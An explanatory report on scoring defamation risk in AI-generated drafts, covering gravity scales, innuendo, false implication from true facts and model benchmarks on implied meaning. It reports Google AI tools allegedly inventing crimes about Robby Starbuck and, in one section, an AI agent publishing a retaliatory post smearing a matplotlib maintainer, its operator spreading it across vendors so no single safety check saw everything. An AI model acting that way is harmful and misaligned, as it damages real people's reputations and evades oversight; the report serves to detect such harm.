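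Under this test, the same words can be defamatory in a national newspaper but not in a message to one friend who doesn't believe them. Gravity is only one of the facts an English court weighs, and a scorer should grade it separately from audience size, which belongs in the final calculation. If the scorer raised gravity because a draft was going to a million readers, it would count those readers twice and exaggerate the risk.

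### What people actually find discrediting

Judges in these cases had to estimate how the public would react, usually without asking them. A scholar named Robinson argues, according to a summary by the National Communication Association, that American judges often rely on personal knowledge and intuition, and that opinion polls would measure reputation better. The most detailed test of such intuitions comes from Australia.

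Baker's *Defamation and the Moral Community* reports a telephone survey of 3,000 randomly selected Australian adults, published in 2008. His team wrote ten short descriptions of media reports, each making a claim about an unnamed person that was neither obviously defamatory nor obviously harmless. They read each description to a different group of 300 respondents and asked whether they would think less of the person.

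Only one of the ten reports lowered the person in the eyes of a majority. It described a married man in powerful public office who was having an affair, and 56% said they would think less of him. The figure was 16% for a man reported to have HIV and 11%, the lowest, for a woman reported to have had one sexual relationship before marriage.

The team also asked 1,000 of the respondents, 100 for each report, how the "ordinary reasonable person" would react. The figure rose for all ten reports, reaching 83% for the affair and 77% for HIV. Baker calculated that if four-person juries drawn at random answered the legal question in the same way, most juries would find eight of the ten reports defamatory, although for nine of the reports most people would not personally think less of the subject.

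Lawyers' expectations were closer to the second set of answers. Of 28 defamation lawyers, 68% predicted that a jury would find the HIV report defamatory, and 71% predicted the same for a report that a woman had told the police about a trivial offence by her husband, even though a court had ruled that such a claim could not be defamatory. Eight judges were more cautious, and most expected a finding of defamation for only three reports.

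Baker attributes the gap mainly to the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media messages influence other people more than oneself. He argues that the legal test favours plaintiffs because jurors are asked about this imagined public. Respondents may also have hidden their own prejudices from the interviewer, which would explain part of the gap. Few people like to tell a stranger that they would think less of someone with HIV, but they can express the same feeling without admitting to it when asked about others. If that happened often, the true figure for HIV lies between 16% and 77%.

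An annotator asked "Would a reasonable person think less of Hale?" may give a much higher answer than one asked "Would you think less of Hale?" It is safer for a scorer to ask both questions and keep the answers separate. Baker's survey predates language models, so it can't show whether they exaggerate in the same way.

Courts also disagree about how many people have to think less of someone for a statement to be defamatory. Baker contrasts two Australian decisions from the early 1980s. In one, the High Court looked for a moral standard common to society generally. In the other, about a doctor who performed lawful abortions, a state appeal court said that disapproval by an "appreciable and reputable" section of the community was enough. With a threshold of 10%, all ten of Baker's reports would be defamatory, but at 50% only the one about the affair would be.

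These percentages measure how many people would think less of someone, but how damaging a meaning is also depends on what those people would do. Suppose that 56 readers in 100 disapprove of a man's affair but would still hire him, while 16 in 100 think less of a man with HIV and half of those 16 would refuse to work with him. The second report could do its subject more harm. The survey also omitted accusations such as theft and rape because there was little doubt how people would react, so it can help grade meanings near the bottom and middle of a scale but not near the top.

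### Sorting the Starbuck allegations

The categories can be tested on the generated accusations at issue in *Starbuck v. Google*. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025. Google has not argued that they are true. When Adams let the case go forward on 24 July 2026, she accepted Starbuck's account only for the purpose of that decision. No court has found that the tools produced these statements or that Google is liable for them.

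The opinion lists the statements without sorting them into per se categories. One reasonable way to sort them under the Restatement's tests is as follows:

| Alleged output about Starbuck | Number | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault, rape or sexual abuse | 9 | Crime and sexual misconduct |
| Stalking, convictions or a criminal record, including a shooting | 6 | Crime |
| Involvement in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | 4 | Crime, if "involved" means that he took part |
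| A nanny's accusation of abuse and neglect | 1 | Crime, if the abuse was criminal |
| "Abusive behavior" toward several women | 1 | None, unless the behaviour was criminal |
| Falsely claiming to have served in the military | 1 | Probably none |

One of the nine sexual accusations arguably fits a third category because it would reflect on Starbuck's fitness as a filmmaker. The accusation was that he had worked in the adult film industry, pressured performers into scenes and exploited people financially. In New York, the sexual category wouldn't apply to any of the nine because Starbuck is a man, but they would still count as accusations of crime.

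Five of the nine say only that women had accused him. Under the English repetition rule, a scorer would still grade the underlying assault.

The claim about military service shows how poorly the categories match how damaging a claim is. Merely lying about having served is generally not a crime in the United States, and Starbuck isn't a soldier by profession, though he could argue that a journalist's work depends on honesty. Another output mentions an old charge for disorderly conduct, which at least concerns an offence, but many readers would think worse of a man who pretended to be a veteran.

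Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google's older chatbot, Bard, allegedly linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Starbuck is not seeking damages for that statement, but an association with white supremacy could end a career, and it also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

The case also illustrates how the same accusation can be labeled differently under different states' laws. Starbuck sued in Delaware for defamation per se. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck had described fears of an attack on his family, and emotional distress is enough to show damages in Tennessee.

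A scorer who merges duplicates counts the four outputs about the riot as one meaning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* summarises all 22 outputs in only 13 entries. Repetition may increase the total harm, but it doesn't make the riot accusation itself worse.

### An illustrative scale

A scorer can use the per se categories to flag an accusation and a separate scale to grade how serious it is. The numbers below are illustrative. No court has adopted them and no study has validated them, so a publisher would need to test them on its own readers. They are for text that states the accusation as fact, gives specific details, and concerns someone whose job is unrelated to the accusation.

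| Gravity | Anchor example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hale moved to Ohio |
| 0.1 | Hale is bad with figures |
| 0.3 | Hale had an affair with a married colleague |
| 0.5 | Hale lied about having a degree |
| 0.7 | Hale stole $40,000 from a charity |
| 0.9 | Hale murdered a business rival |
| 1 | Hale sexually abused a child |

The grader first asks which anchor the meaning most resembles, and whether it is more or less damaging than that anchor. People usually find this easier than inventing a number, and graders who disagree can say which anchor they disagree about. Pretending to be a veteran would probably score about 0.5, near the false-degree anchor, and a charge of disorderly conduct around 0.2.

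Three adjustments then fit the anchor to the draft:

gravity = min(1, anchor + role) × specificity × level

Role is 0.2 if the accusation concerns duties or trust that the person's position depends on, and 0 otherwise. Specificity is 1 if the text identifies what the person did and 0.8 if it makes only a general charge. Level is 1 if the allegation level is guilt, 0.7 if it is grounds to suspect and 0.4 if it is grounds to investigate. The middle value is fairly high because readers often interpret suspicion as guilt.

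| Meaning about Hale as the food bank's treasurer | Calculation | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| She stole $40,000 from it | (0.7 + 0.2) × 1 × 1 | 0.90 |
| There are grounds to suspect that she stole it | (0.7 + 0.2) × 1 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| There are grounds to investigate whether she stole it | (0.7 + 0.2) × 1 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| She is dishonest | (0.5 + 0.2) × 0.8 × 1 | 0.56 |
| She is bad with figures | (0.1 + 0.2) × 1 × 1 | 0.30 |

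The role adjustment is added to the anchor score because a multiplier would barely change small anchors. An allegation of being bad with figures hardly matters for a gardener, but its gravity score triples for a treasurer. The adjustment applies only to abilities or qualities the job requires. Fame should not affect the gravity score, because it matters mainly through the size of the audience and the fault that a public figure has to prove.

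The formula is least reliable for the worst accusations. It gives 0.4 to "there are grounds to investigate whether Hale sexually abused a child", less than the 0.5 it gives to lying about a degree. Most parents would surely react more strongly to the first accusation. A publisher could correct this by setting a minimum score, such as 0.7, for any accusation of child abuse, whatever its level. Vague wording can cause a similar error, since "what Hale did to those children" names no act and leaves readers to imagine the worst.

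## Hints, questions and meanings that depend on outside knowledge

A program must identify a meaning before it can score its gravity, but a draft can accuse someone without stating the accusation in any sentence. "The new treasurer is honest" praises the new treasurer, but it may also damage the previous one's reputation by implying dishonesty. To find the accusation, the program has to infer why the writer included those words, as readers do without noticing.

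### How a true sentence can accuse

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation of how a remark can convey more than it states in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in conversation normally cooperate, so listeners expect a speaker to follow certain rules, or maxims: to give enough information but not too much, to say only what the speaker has grounds to believe, to stay relevant, and to be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually assume the speaker is still cooperating and look for an unstated belief that would make the remark sensible. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature.

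Lawyers have a favourite example, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libel by Implication* retells. A ship's first mate resents his captain, who never drinks, and writes in the log, "Captain sober today." The entry is true. A reader gets from it to an accusation roughly like this:

1. The mate wrote that the captain was sober today.
2. People use a log to record things worth noting, and the mate knows that.
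3. If the captain were sober every day, his sobriety would be no more worth noting than his boots.
4. The mate presumably had a reason for the entry, so today must have been unusual.
5. He could expect readers to think so, and he did nothing to prevent it.
6. The entry therefore conveys that the captain is usually drunk.

The third step depends on the kind of document. If the shipping company required a sobriety entry for every officer every day, the same words would convey nothing about the captain's habits. A scorer can't take this step reliably without information about the kind of document.

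A writer can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. "Captain sober today" hints that the captain is usually drunk, but "Captain sober today, as on every day of the voyage" is consistent and harmless. "Hale stole the money, but she didn't take it" contradicts itself. A scorer can therefore tell an implied accusation from a stated one by adding a denial and checking whether the text still makes sense.

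People can also imply something by leaving information out. Grice imagined a professor whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance, which implies that the candidate is not good at philosophy. Researchers use similar items to test language models. In one from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), you ask Betsy how Alex's talent-show performance went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The model is expected to infer that the performance was dull.

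### Hints the writer can deny

If the captain complained, the mate could say that he had only recorded a fact. Elisabeth Camp, a philosopher at Rutgers University, studies this kind of denial in *Just saying, just kidding*. She describes how mobsters, politicians and ordinary people use innocuous words to send a second message "off record".

Her earlier account, as summarised in Schlombs's *Is Speaker-Meaning without Common Ground Uptake Possible?*, relies on common ground, the set of things that both sides openly treat as accepted. A speaker who insinuates something intends the listener to believe it but keeps it out of the common ground, and can therefore deny it later. Schlombs finds it puzzling that someone could want an audience to believe a claim and also want the claim never to become shared. Whatever the solution, the listener's belief doesn't depend on the speaker admitting to the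 insinuation. A reader who suspects Hale because of the sentence about her driveway will go on suspecting her even if the writer insists that it was about paving.

Camp argues that this protection has limits. Speakers are answerable for an off-record message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. Her test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand the words, whatever the actual speaker claims to have intended. She is writing about everyday talk, politics and speech that assists crime, but English judges also ignore the writer's intention when they decide what a publication means. This approach suits generated text because a scorer doesn't have to settle whether a language model can intend anything.

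But her condition would be too strict for flagging drafts. "Hale bought a sports car in May" has plenty of innocent readings, yet in an article about missing money, most readers may infer that Hale took it. A scorer can record that a hint is deniable, which may matter to a lawyer, without rating it as less serious.

### Six forms to look for

| Form | Example | What readers may conclude |
|---|---|---|
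| Leading question | "Did Dana Hale help herself to the food bank's money?" | Someone has a reason to ask |
| Pointed denial | "Nobody has proved that Hale is a thief." | People suspect that she is |
| Irrelevant detail | "Hale, who bought a sports car in May, presented the accounts." | The car explains something in the accounts |
| Scare quotes | "Hale claimed $9,000 in 'expenses'." | They weren't real expenses |
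| "Sources say" | "Sources say Hale has some explaining to do." | Insiders know of misconduct |
| Unexplained contrast | "The previous treasurer, at least, was honest." | Hale is not |

All six forms also have innocent uses. Quotation marks may enclose an actual quotation, and the sports car belongs in a story about a raffle in which Hale won it. A scorer that flagged every use of these forms would give an editor too many false alarms. When one appears, the scorer should look for an implied meaning, write it out, and grade it like any other meaning. If the scorer can't complete a sentence such as "this suggests that Hale...", there is probably nothing to flag.

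### What readers do with questions and denials

*Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner and colleagues, 1981) tested two of these forms in three experiments. Participants read newspaper-style headlines about people they did not know, then gave their impressions of those people. Applied to Hale, the four types of headline would be an assertion ("Hale linked to charity theft"), a question ("Is Hale linked to charity theft?"), a denial ("Hale not linked to charity theft") and a neutral item ("Hale arrives in city"). The assertion did the most damage, and the question did almost as much. The denial did less, but it still left a worse impression than the neutral headline.

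In a follow-up paper, *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed that this happens because observers, knowing the rules of conversation, assume that a questioner has some evidence for asking. They then treat the question itself as weak evidence. This is the fourth step of the ship's-log reasoning, applied to a question. The paper also proposed that a person answering a leading question tries to be cooperative and so gives an answer that misleads observers further. An AI system that summarises an interview could reproduce both problems.

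More recent work extends the finding to false beliefs about events. *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018), a press summary of a study by Lyons, Merola and Reifler with about 1,000 participants, reports that implication alone significantly increased belief in false claims. Because the summary concerns conspiracy theories, it supports the general point about hints more than any estimate of harm to a named person.

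The result on denials makes generated text harder to score, because chatbots produce many denials. "I found no evidence that Hale stole the money" can be an antidote for a user who asked about the theft. If an agent puts the same sentence in a short profile of Hale when nobody asked about theft, the denial introduces the suspicion. A scorer should check whether the reader had already encountered the accusation before giving credit for a denial.

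### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post that mixed open criticism with hints. The post attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement and that Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent behind the account replied with a link to the post. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors.

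404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces the opening of the post. The opening states as fact that matplotlib closed the agent's request and that Shambaugh closed it because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The second claim is partly right, but it presents a restriction on the task as one man's decision.

The opening also insinuates that his motive was bad. Before giving the reason for the closure, it denies three respectable ones: that the change was wrong, that it broke something, and that the code was poor. These denials leave readers with the impression that no good reason existed. "Let that sink in" then prompts readers to draw a conclusion without stating one.

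The rest of the post was apparently blunter. 404 Media reports that it accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". *When Bots Byte Back*, a commentary on Substack, describes accusations of discrimination, insecurity and ego, and speculation about his psychology. An English court might well treat such claims about motive as opinion, as the judges did in the Soho Theatre case. The claims could still hurt a maintainer, whose position depends on judging other people's work fairly. On the illustrative gravity scale, "he rejects good work out of prejudice" might score 0.4, with 0.2 for the failing and 0.2 for his role.

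Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he expected that a person who found it by searching for his name would be confused, but hoped they would ask him about it or click through to GitHub and understand. He was less sure how another AI agent would interpret it. Developers who know about the restriction see a routine closure, but a recruiter's screening software may pick up only the accusation of discrimination.

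The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. According to another of Shambaugh's posts, copied on Longterm Wiki, this person said that the agent was a "social experiment" and that they had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A safety check at any one of those companies might therefore have missed the attack. A check just before publication would have had the whole post to examine.

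### When only some readers see the accusation

In the Shambaugh case, outside knowledge makes a text less damaging, but with innuendo in the strict legal sense, a text looks harmless until a reader adds a fact that makes it damaging.

The leading English example of a meaning that depends on outside knowledge is *Cassidy v Daily Mirror Newspapers* (1929). The newspaper printed a photograph of a racehorse owner with a young woman and announced their engagement. Most readers saw nothing wrong. But the man already had a wife, and people who knew her concluded that she had been living with him while pretending to be married, which was a serious accusation against a woman at the time. The Court of Appeal upheld the wife's award of £500, although the newspaper had not known she existed.

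In *Tolley v J. S. Fry & Sons* (1931), a chocolate company published, without his consent, a caricature of the leading amateur golfer Cyril Tolley with a bar of its chocolate sticking out of his pocket. To most people the drawing was a cheerful advertisement, but readers who knew the rules of amateur sport could infer that he had taken money for the endorsement and was only pretending to be an amateur. The House of Lords held that the advertisement could carry that meaning.

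American lawyers call a written statement of this kind "libel per quod". *The Problem of Indirect Defamation* (Cohn, 1993) describes a case much like Mrs Cassidy's, *Solotaire v Cowles Magazines*. An article called a man a bachelor although he had been married for 22 years, and his wife claimed that the article implied "unchaste and indecent cohabitation". In *Ellsworth v Martindale-Hubbell Law Directory*, a lawyer complained about his rating in a professional directory. The rating meant nothing without a confidential key, and the court dismissed his case because he had not claimed any specific losses.

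Many states required proof of loss in such cases. Cohn explains the reasoning: few readers will know the extra fact, so the harm is likely to be smaller. That may be true on average, but the few who know can be the people whose opinion matters most. Mrs Cassidy's reputation depended on her neighbours and friends, who were also the readers most likely to know she was married.

### Finding out what readers know

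To catch accusations that depend on outside knowledge, a scorer has to predict who will read the draft, retrieve facts those readers are likely to know, and score the draft again with each fact added.

A scorer that checks only the people named in a draft would miss the defamatory meaning of the Cassidy announcement, which did not mention the wife. The scorer would have to look up the man's close relationships and check what the announcement implies about each person. For Tolley, it would need one search to find that he was an amateur and another to find what amateurs may not do. The second search is easy to forget because it concerns the rules for amateurs and doesn't mention the golfer.

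Too many facts could change a text's meaning for a scorer to check them all. The search can sensibly start with marriages and partnerships, the rules of the person's profession, the reputation of any address or organisation in the draft, and existing allegations. Databases will rarely contain facts that only friends know, so a clean result means only that the scorer found no accusation using the facts it had.

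The scorer should record each meaning with an estimate of how many readers would understand it. Suppose a newsletter reports that Hale spent Friday evening at 14 Mill Lane, and 40 of its 2,000 subscribers know about the casino there. The scorer should grade "Hale gambles illegally" at its full gravity and record an audience of 40. If the 40 include the food bank's trustees, the editor will want to know that too.

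Coded group language needs the same treatment, because a word can mean one thing to the public and another to members of a group. On the misogynist forum Incels, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the initials of a killer its users admire. An outsider who read that a man had "talked about going ER" might think he meant a hospital emergency room.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, measured how much context a model needs to decode such terms. They collected 19.4 million posts from Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, asked Llama 3.3 to define terms from each, and had experts mark the answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model had only the word and a general explanation of in-group language. The figure rose to 90.3% when it also had fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. The models did worse on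 Stormfront, partly because Incels users build new words from familiar parts.

Context helped less with deciding whether a word was coded. Example posts led most models to catch more coded terms but also to flag more ordinary ones. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested models on Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, found a similar trade-off between them. The model with the highest recall had lower precision, and none was best on every measure. A scorer could therefore start by flagging suspicious words broadly, then retrieve real examples of each word before deciding what it means.

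### How well models take a hint

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare language models with people on implied meaning, though none is about defamation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used 271 items, including short written exchanges and excerpts from real telephone calls. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese, partly on dialogue from television comedies. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested 12 models on what a speaker was implying with a question such as "Don't you feel cold?" in different situations.

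| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Written exchanges (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone calls (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 78% | 60% |
| Remarks that break a Gricean maxim, English comedy (Cao and colleagues) | 79% | 87% |
| The same, Chinese comedy (Cao and colleagues) | 91% | 90% |
| Questions with an implied meaning, hard items (Arai and Ren) | 88% | 67% |

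The comedy results are the most encouraging for a scorer, because "Captain sober today" also works by breaking a maxim. But the high scores come from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 65% on the English items and Llama 3.3 70B only 47%. The human figures come from just ten native speakers of each language. The gap in the last row probably overstates the models' weakness, since Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people had disagreed about them. Their introduction also gives a higher best score, 76% for GPT-4o, than their results table does.

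All eight models in Cao and colleagues' study did worse on the comedy dialogue than on items researchers wrote for testing. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75% to 47% on the English maxim items. A scorer that does well on tidy invented examples, like those about Hale, may therefore do much worse on real drafts.

Literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors on the comedy dialogue than of people's errors. For English remarks that broke a maxim, the shares were 65% for the models and 60% for people. For irony in Chinese, they were 76% and 15%. A model that makes this mistake would take the statement that the captain was sober literally and miss the defamatory implication.

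Asking a model to reason at length may make this worse. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested how models read "some" and "or". "Hale passed some of the donations to the food bank" normally suggests that she kept the rest, although it is strictly true if she passed on everything. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read at least one of the two words significantly more literally. With Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that took the implied meaning of "some" fell by 51 percentage points. Four models moved the other way, and DeepSeek-V4 became more sensitive to the implied meaning of "some". A publisher should test its own model with reasoning on and off before choosing a setting.

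Explaining Grice's theory in the prompt also has mixed results. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), it raised one small model's accuracy on broken maxims from 56% to 68% but barely changed that of two others. Training on examples may be more reliable. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues found in *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) that tools for judging whether one statement follows from another struggled when the first only implied the second. The models the researchers trained on such cases could apply the skill to new subjects.

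A model can answer correctly without understanding the text. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked models only about the implied belief. Two models still got every "some" item right, so they may have been relying on what is usually true. A scorer could likewise report the meaning that Hale stole the money because stories about treasurers and missing funds often end that way. One safeguard is to ask the model about the accusation without showing it the draft, and to distrust any finding it still makes.

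The same researchers tested whether models detect when a later remark weakens an earlier hint. In one telephone call, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays there, and a later remark that the house is taking up time weakens that suggestion. On the telephone items, the best model detected the hint and then treated it as less likely after the second remark in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. A scorer with this weakness could miss an insinuation, or flag an article whose last paragraph clears Hale.

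Models can also infer hostility that isn't there, which Arai and Ren call malintent attribution. In one of their items, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took it as a kind offer. A model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it gave too much weight to the word "confidently". A scorer would make the equivalent error if it treated every mention of Hale's car as a hint about the missing money.

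Arai and Ren tried prompts that told models to interpret speakers charitably, to avoid conclusions the context didn't support, or to work through the question, the situation and the speaker's intention in order. The prompts helped small models considerably but hardly changed larger ones. GPT-5-nano rose from 41% to 73% on the full set of items, with the last approach giving the largest gain. The charitable prompt carries a risk for defamation work, because people who insinuate things rely on charitable readers. A publisher that uses it should test it on real insinuations as well as harmless drafts, and count how many insinuations the model no longer catches.

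## False implications built from true facts

A draft can also damage someone by leading readers to believe something false, even if its facts are correct, its tone is flat, and it contains no leading questions, pointed denials or loaded quotation marks.

The standard American example is a six-sentence item that the Memphis Press-Scimitar printed in June 1971. It reported that Ruth Nichols had gone to hospital with a bullet wound in her arm and that the police were holding a 40-year-old woman. According to the item, the woman had arrived at the Nichols home on Thursday night, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and fired at him and then at Mrs Nichols.

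Many readers concluded that the woman had caught Mrs Nichols and the man having an affair. Callers told Mrs Nichols that she had "finally got caught", and she changed her phone number four times. But her own husband and two neighbours were in the living room with her and the man, and they were all talking when the woman arrived at about three in the afternoon.

The newspaper argued that each fact in the item was true. Mrs Nichols did have a bullet wound, the police did arrest a suspect, and the suspect did find her own husband at Mrs Nichols's house. The trial judge had ended the case without letting the jury decide, ruling that the item was not libel by implication and that Mrs Nichols had not proved fault or specific losses. Brock (1978), in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, held for the Tennessee Supreme Court that truth is a complete defence only when the damaging meaning is itself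 true. The court had to ask whether the item "would have a different effect on the mind of the reader" than the truth would have had. Nobody who knew that Mrs Nichols's husband and the neighbours were also there would have inferred an affair. The court sent her claim back for a new trial without deciding whether the newspaper was liable.

The newspaper's list of true facts left out the time of day. The item said "night", but according to both police reports, the shooting happened in mid-afternoon. Brock did not rely on that mistake, and correcting it would probably not have helped Mrs Nichols much.

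To apply Brock's test, a scorer can write down what a reader would conclude from the draft, add the missing facts, and write down what the reader would conclude then. If the damaging conclusion disappears, the omission caused it.

The procedure works only if the scorer has the missing facts. The Memphis police wrote an arrest report that mentioned only Mrs Nichols and the other couple at the scene, and an offence report that also included her husband and the neighbours. The two sides disagreed about whether both reports were available when the reporter wrote his story. A scorer given only the arrest report would have found nothing missing.

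Judges have not always been so willing to find defamation in what a statement implies. Brock recalls a 1608 case in which the speaker said "Sir Thomas Holt struck his cook on the head with a cleaver" and added that half the head lay on each shoulder. The court found no slander because the speaker had not said that the cook was dead.

### Facts placed side by side

Prosser and Keeton's textbook on American tort law describes two ways of building a false implication from accurate facts. A publisher can juxtapose facts so that they seem connected, or leave out facts that would have prevented the inference.

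In *Toney v. WCCO Television*, White (1996), a retired US Supreme Court justice sitting on a federal appeals court, applied that description to a television report about stolen pets. In May 1992 the Minneapolis station WCCO reported that some dealers were selling stolen dogs to research laboratories. It named Julian Toney, a licensed dealer who supplied about a thousand dogs a year to the University of Minnesota. It said his records contradicted what he had told the station about where he got his dogs, and that the US Department of Agriculture was investigating him for falsifying records. The passages about Toney did not say he had sold a stolen dog, but he argued that viewers would think he had.

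The trial judge had divided the report into seven statements about Toney. He found five harmless and the other two true, and dismissed the case. White revived the claim about the implied meaning. He relied partly on a 1909 Minnesota ruling that a court cannot split an article in two and clear each half separately. He left open whether the report had defamed Toney.

White also doubted one of the supposedly true statements. WCCO said Toney claimed he "seldom" got dogs from pounds, but that his 1990 records showed the opposite. The station relied on four pages with 20 entries, and Toney said he had handled about 5,000 dogs that year. Even if every entry involved a pound, "seldom" could have been accurate. A fact-checker who confirmed only that the entries existed would have missed this.

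The report also said that no one was accusing major research institutions of seeking out stolen pets, but it did not say the same about the dealers. A viewer could easily infer that the dealers were the ones under suspicion.

White's opinion describes a shorter example, *Karnes v. Milo Beauty and Barber Supply*. An auditor wrote in a memo that "Store # 190" was stealing money from the cash register, then asked how much more "noncompliance" the company must tolerate from Nan Karnes. The auditor accused the store of theft and Karnes of breaking procedures, but a Minnesota appeals court held that a jury could read the two sentences together to mean that she was stealing or letting others steal.

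The order of the facts can also matter. In *McNair v. Hearst*, a Seattle newspaper ran the headline "The High Cost of a Divorce" above a story about a woman who had hired a divorce lawyer five years earlier. The opening said that the lawyer now owned the house she had received in the settlement. Readers learned only later that he had charged $3,000 and got the house after the estranged husband failed to make the payments. The court left a jury to decide whether this explanation corrected the impression the opening gave. An AI system that summarised only the first two paragraphs of such a story would repeat the false impression and omit the explanation.

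### Facts left out

*Todd M. Stevens Vs. Iowa Newspapers, Inc., Susan Harman And Erik Brooks* (Larson, 2007) involved a missing fact about a professional custom, rather than about who else was in the room, as in *Nichols*. Todd Stevens wrote a sports column for the Ames Tribune in Iowa. When he left in 2002 after a disagreement, the newspaper printed his farewell column beside a reply from its sports editor, Susan Harman, who wrote that he "rarely attended events upon which he wrote columns".

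Harman wrote that Stevens rarely attended the events he wrote about in his columns. This was true, since Stevens admitted attending only about 18% of them. But Harman admitted that professional standards did not require opinion columnists to attend, and Stevens argued that readers who didn't know this would think he made things up. The Iowa Supreme Court held that a jury could agree with him, and could find that Harman had recklessly disregarded the truth because she knew the fact she left out.

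Harman had also written that an earlier draft of his contained "numerous factual errors". The court rejected his claim over that remark because the draft did contain errors and nothing suggested that Harman had withheld a fact that would have changed the impression it gave.

Leaving out a reason can have the same effect. White describes Mark Phipps, a petrol station cashier in Minnesota. In 1984 a customer asked him to put leaded petrol in a car designed for unleaded. He was willing to sell her unleaded but refused to sell her leaded because he believed it was illegal, and his manager fired him. The company later told a state agency that Phipps had been rude to customers and "may have refused to provide full service to a handicapped customer". That suggests he turned her away because of her disability. Adding the word "leaded" and a line about the law would have prevented the inference.

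A scorer could find the neighbours in *Nichols* by comparing the item with the offence report. For Stevens, it would need information about what newspapers expect of columnists, and sources about Stevens himself might not include it. Phrases such as "rarely attended", "failed to respond" and "without a licence" should therefore prompt the scorer to check whether anyone expected the person to attend, respond or hold a licence.

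Leaving out a fact does not always change what a story implies. Hall (1993), in *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder, Incorporated*, considered a newspaper story reporting that a charity had ended 1989 with a negative bank balance of $39,486. The charity's founder complained that the story should have mentioned its other assets. But the charity also had unpaid bills, and its own tax return showed that it owed $55,205 more than it owned. A fuller account would have left readers with much the same impression.

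### Why courts hold back

Decisions like *Nichols* are rare. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, every statement omits something, and a critic can always argue that the full story would have conveyed a somewhat different message. If that were enough, almost anyone who disliked an accurate article could sue over it.

Courts also worry about asking publishers to predict what readers will infer. In *Woods v. Evansville Press*, a federal appeals court held that a publisher writing about public matters cannot be expected to guess every inference a jury might draw and rule out the false ones. A reporter who faced that burden might leave out true and useful facts.

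Some courts are especially reluctant to allow these claims when the person suing is a public official. In *Diesen v. Hessburg*, a Minnesota county attorney won a jury verdict over articles about how he prosecuted domestic violence. The state's highest court overturned it, and its lead opinion said a public official generally has no claim over a false implication drawn from true statements. White read that ruling as leaving private people free to sue.

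Iowa went further and let even public figures sue over false implications. Larson reasoned that otherwise a publisher could choose and arrange true statements to do as much damage as a lie. He quoted a law review article arguing that refusing such claims would reward writers who were skilled at hiding accusations in neutral language. Public figures in Iowa must still prove actual malice, so a reporter who missed an implication through ordinary carelessness would not be liable to them.

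Such claims still get past the early stages of litigation. The Volokh Conspiracy's discussion of *Nichols* responded to news that Alexis Wilkins, the FBI director's girlfriend, could go forward with a suit for libel by implication.

### The competing tests

American courts limit these claims in several ways. The strictest is the endorsement test, whose wording *Chapin* made well known. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Roger Chapin's charity sold $15 packs of snacks for the public to send to American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported "hefty mark-ups", asked whether the soldiers or Chapin would benefit more, and said it was not clear where the rest of the money went. Chapin argued that the story implied he was pocketing it, and sought $150 million.

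Hall held that someone who sues over literally true facts must make an especially rigorous showing. Readers must reasonably be able to draw the false inference, and the language must also "affirmatively suggest that the author intends or endorses the inference". He found that the story only invited readers to ask about the money. The story gave the basis for its estimates and reported Chapin's reason for refusing an interview.

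The case also provides the best argument for the test. The reporter had estimated that the snacks cost about $8 wholesale, but they cost $5.50, so the mark-up was larger than he suspected. A rule that made him liable for readers' suspicions would have discouraged a fair question about a charity's finances.

But the test can underestimate how much questions influence readers. Hall wrote that "inquiry itself" is not accusation, while Wegner and colleagues found in experiments with headlines that a question damaged a person's image almost as much as an assertion did.

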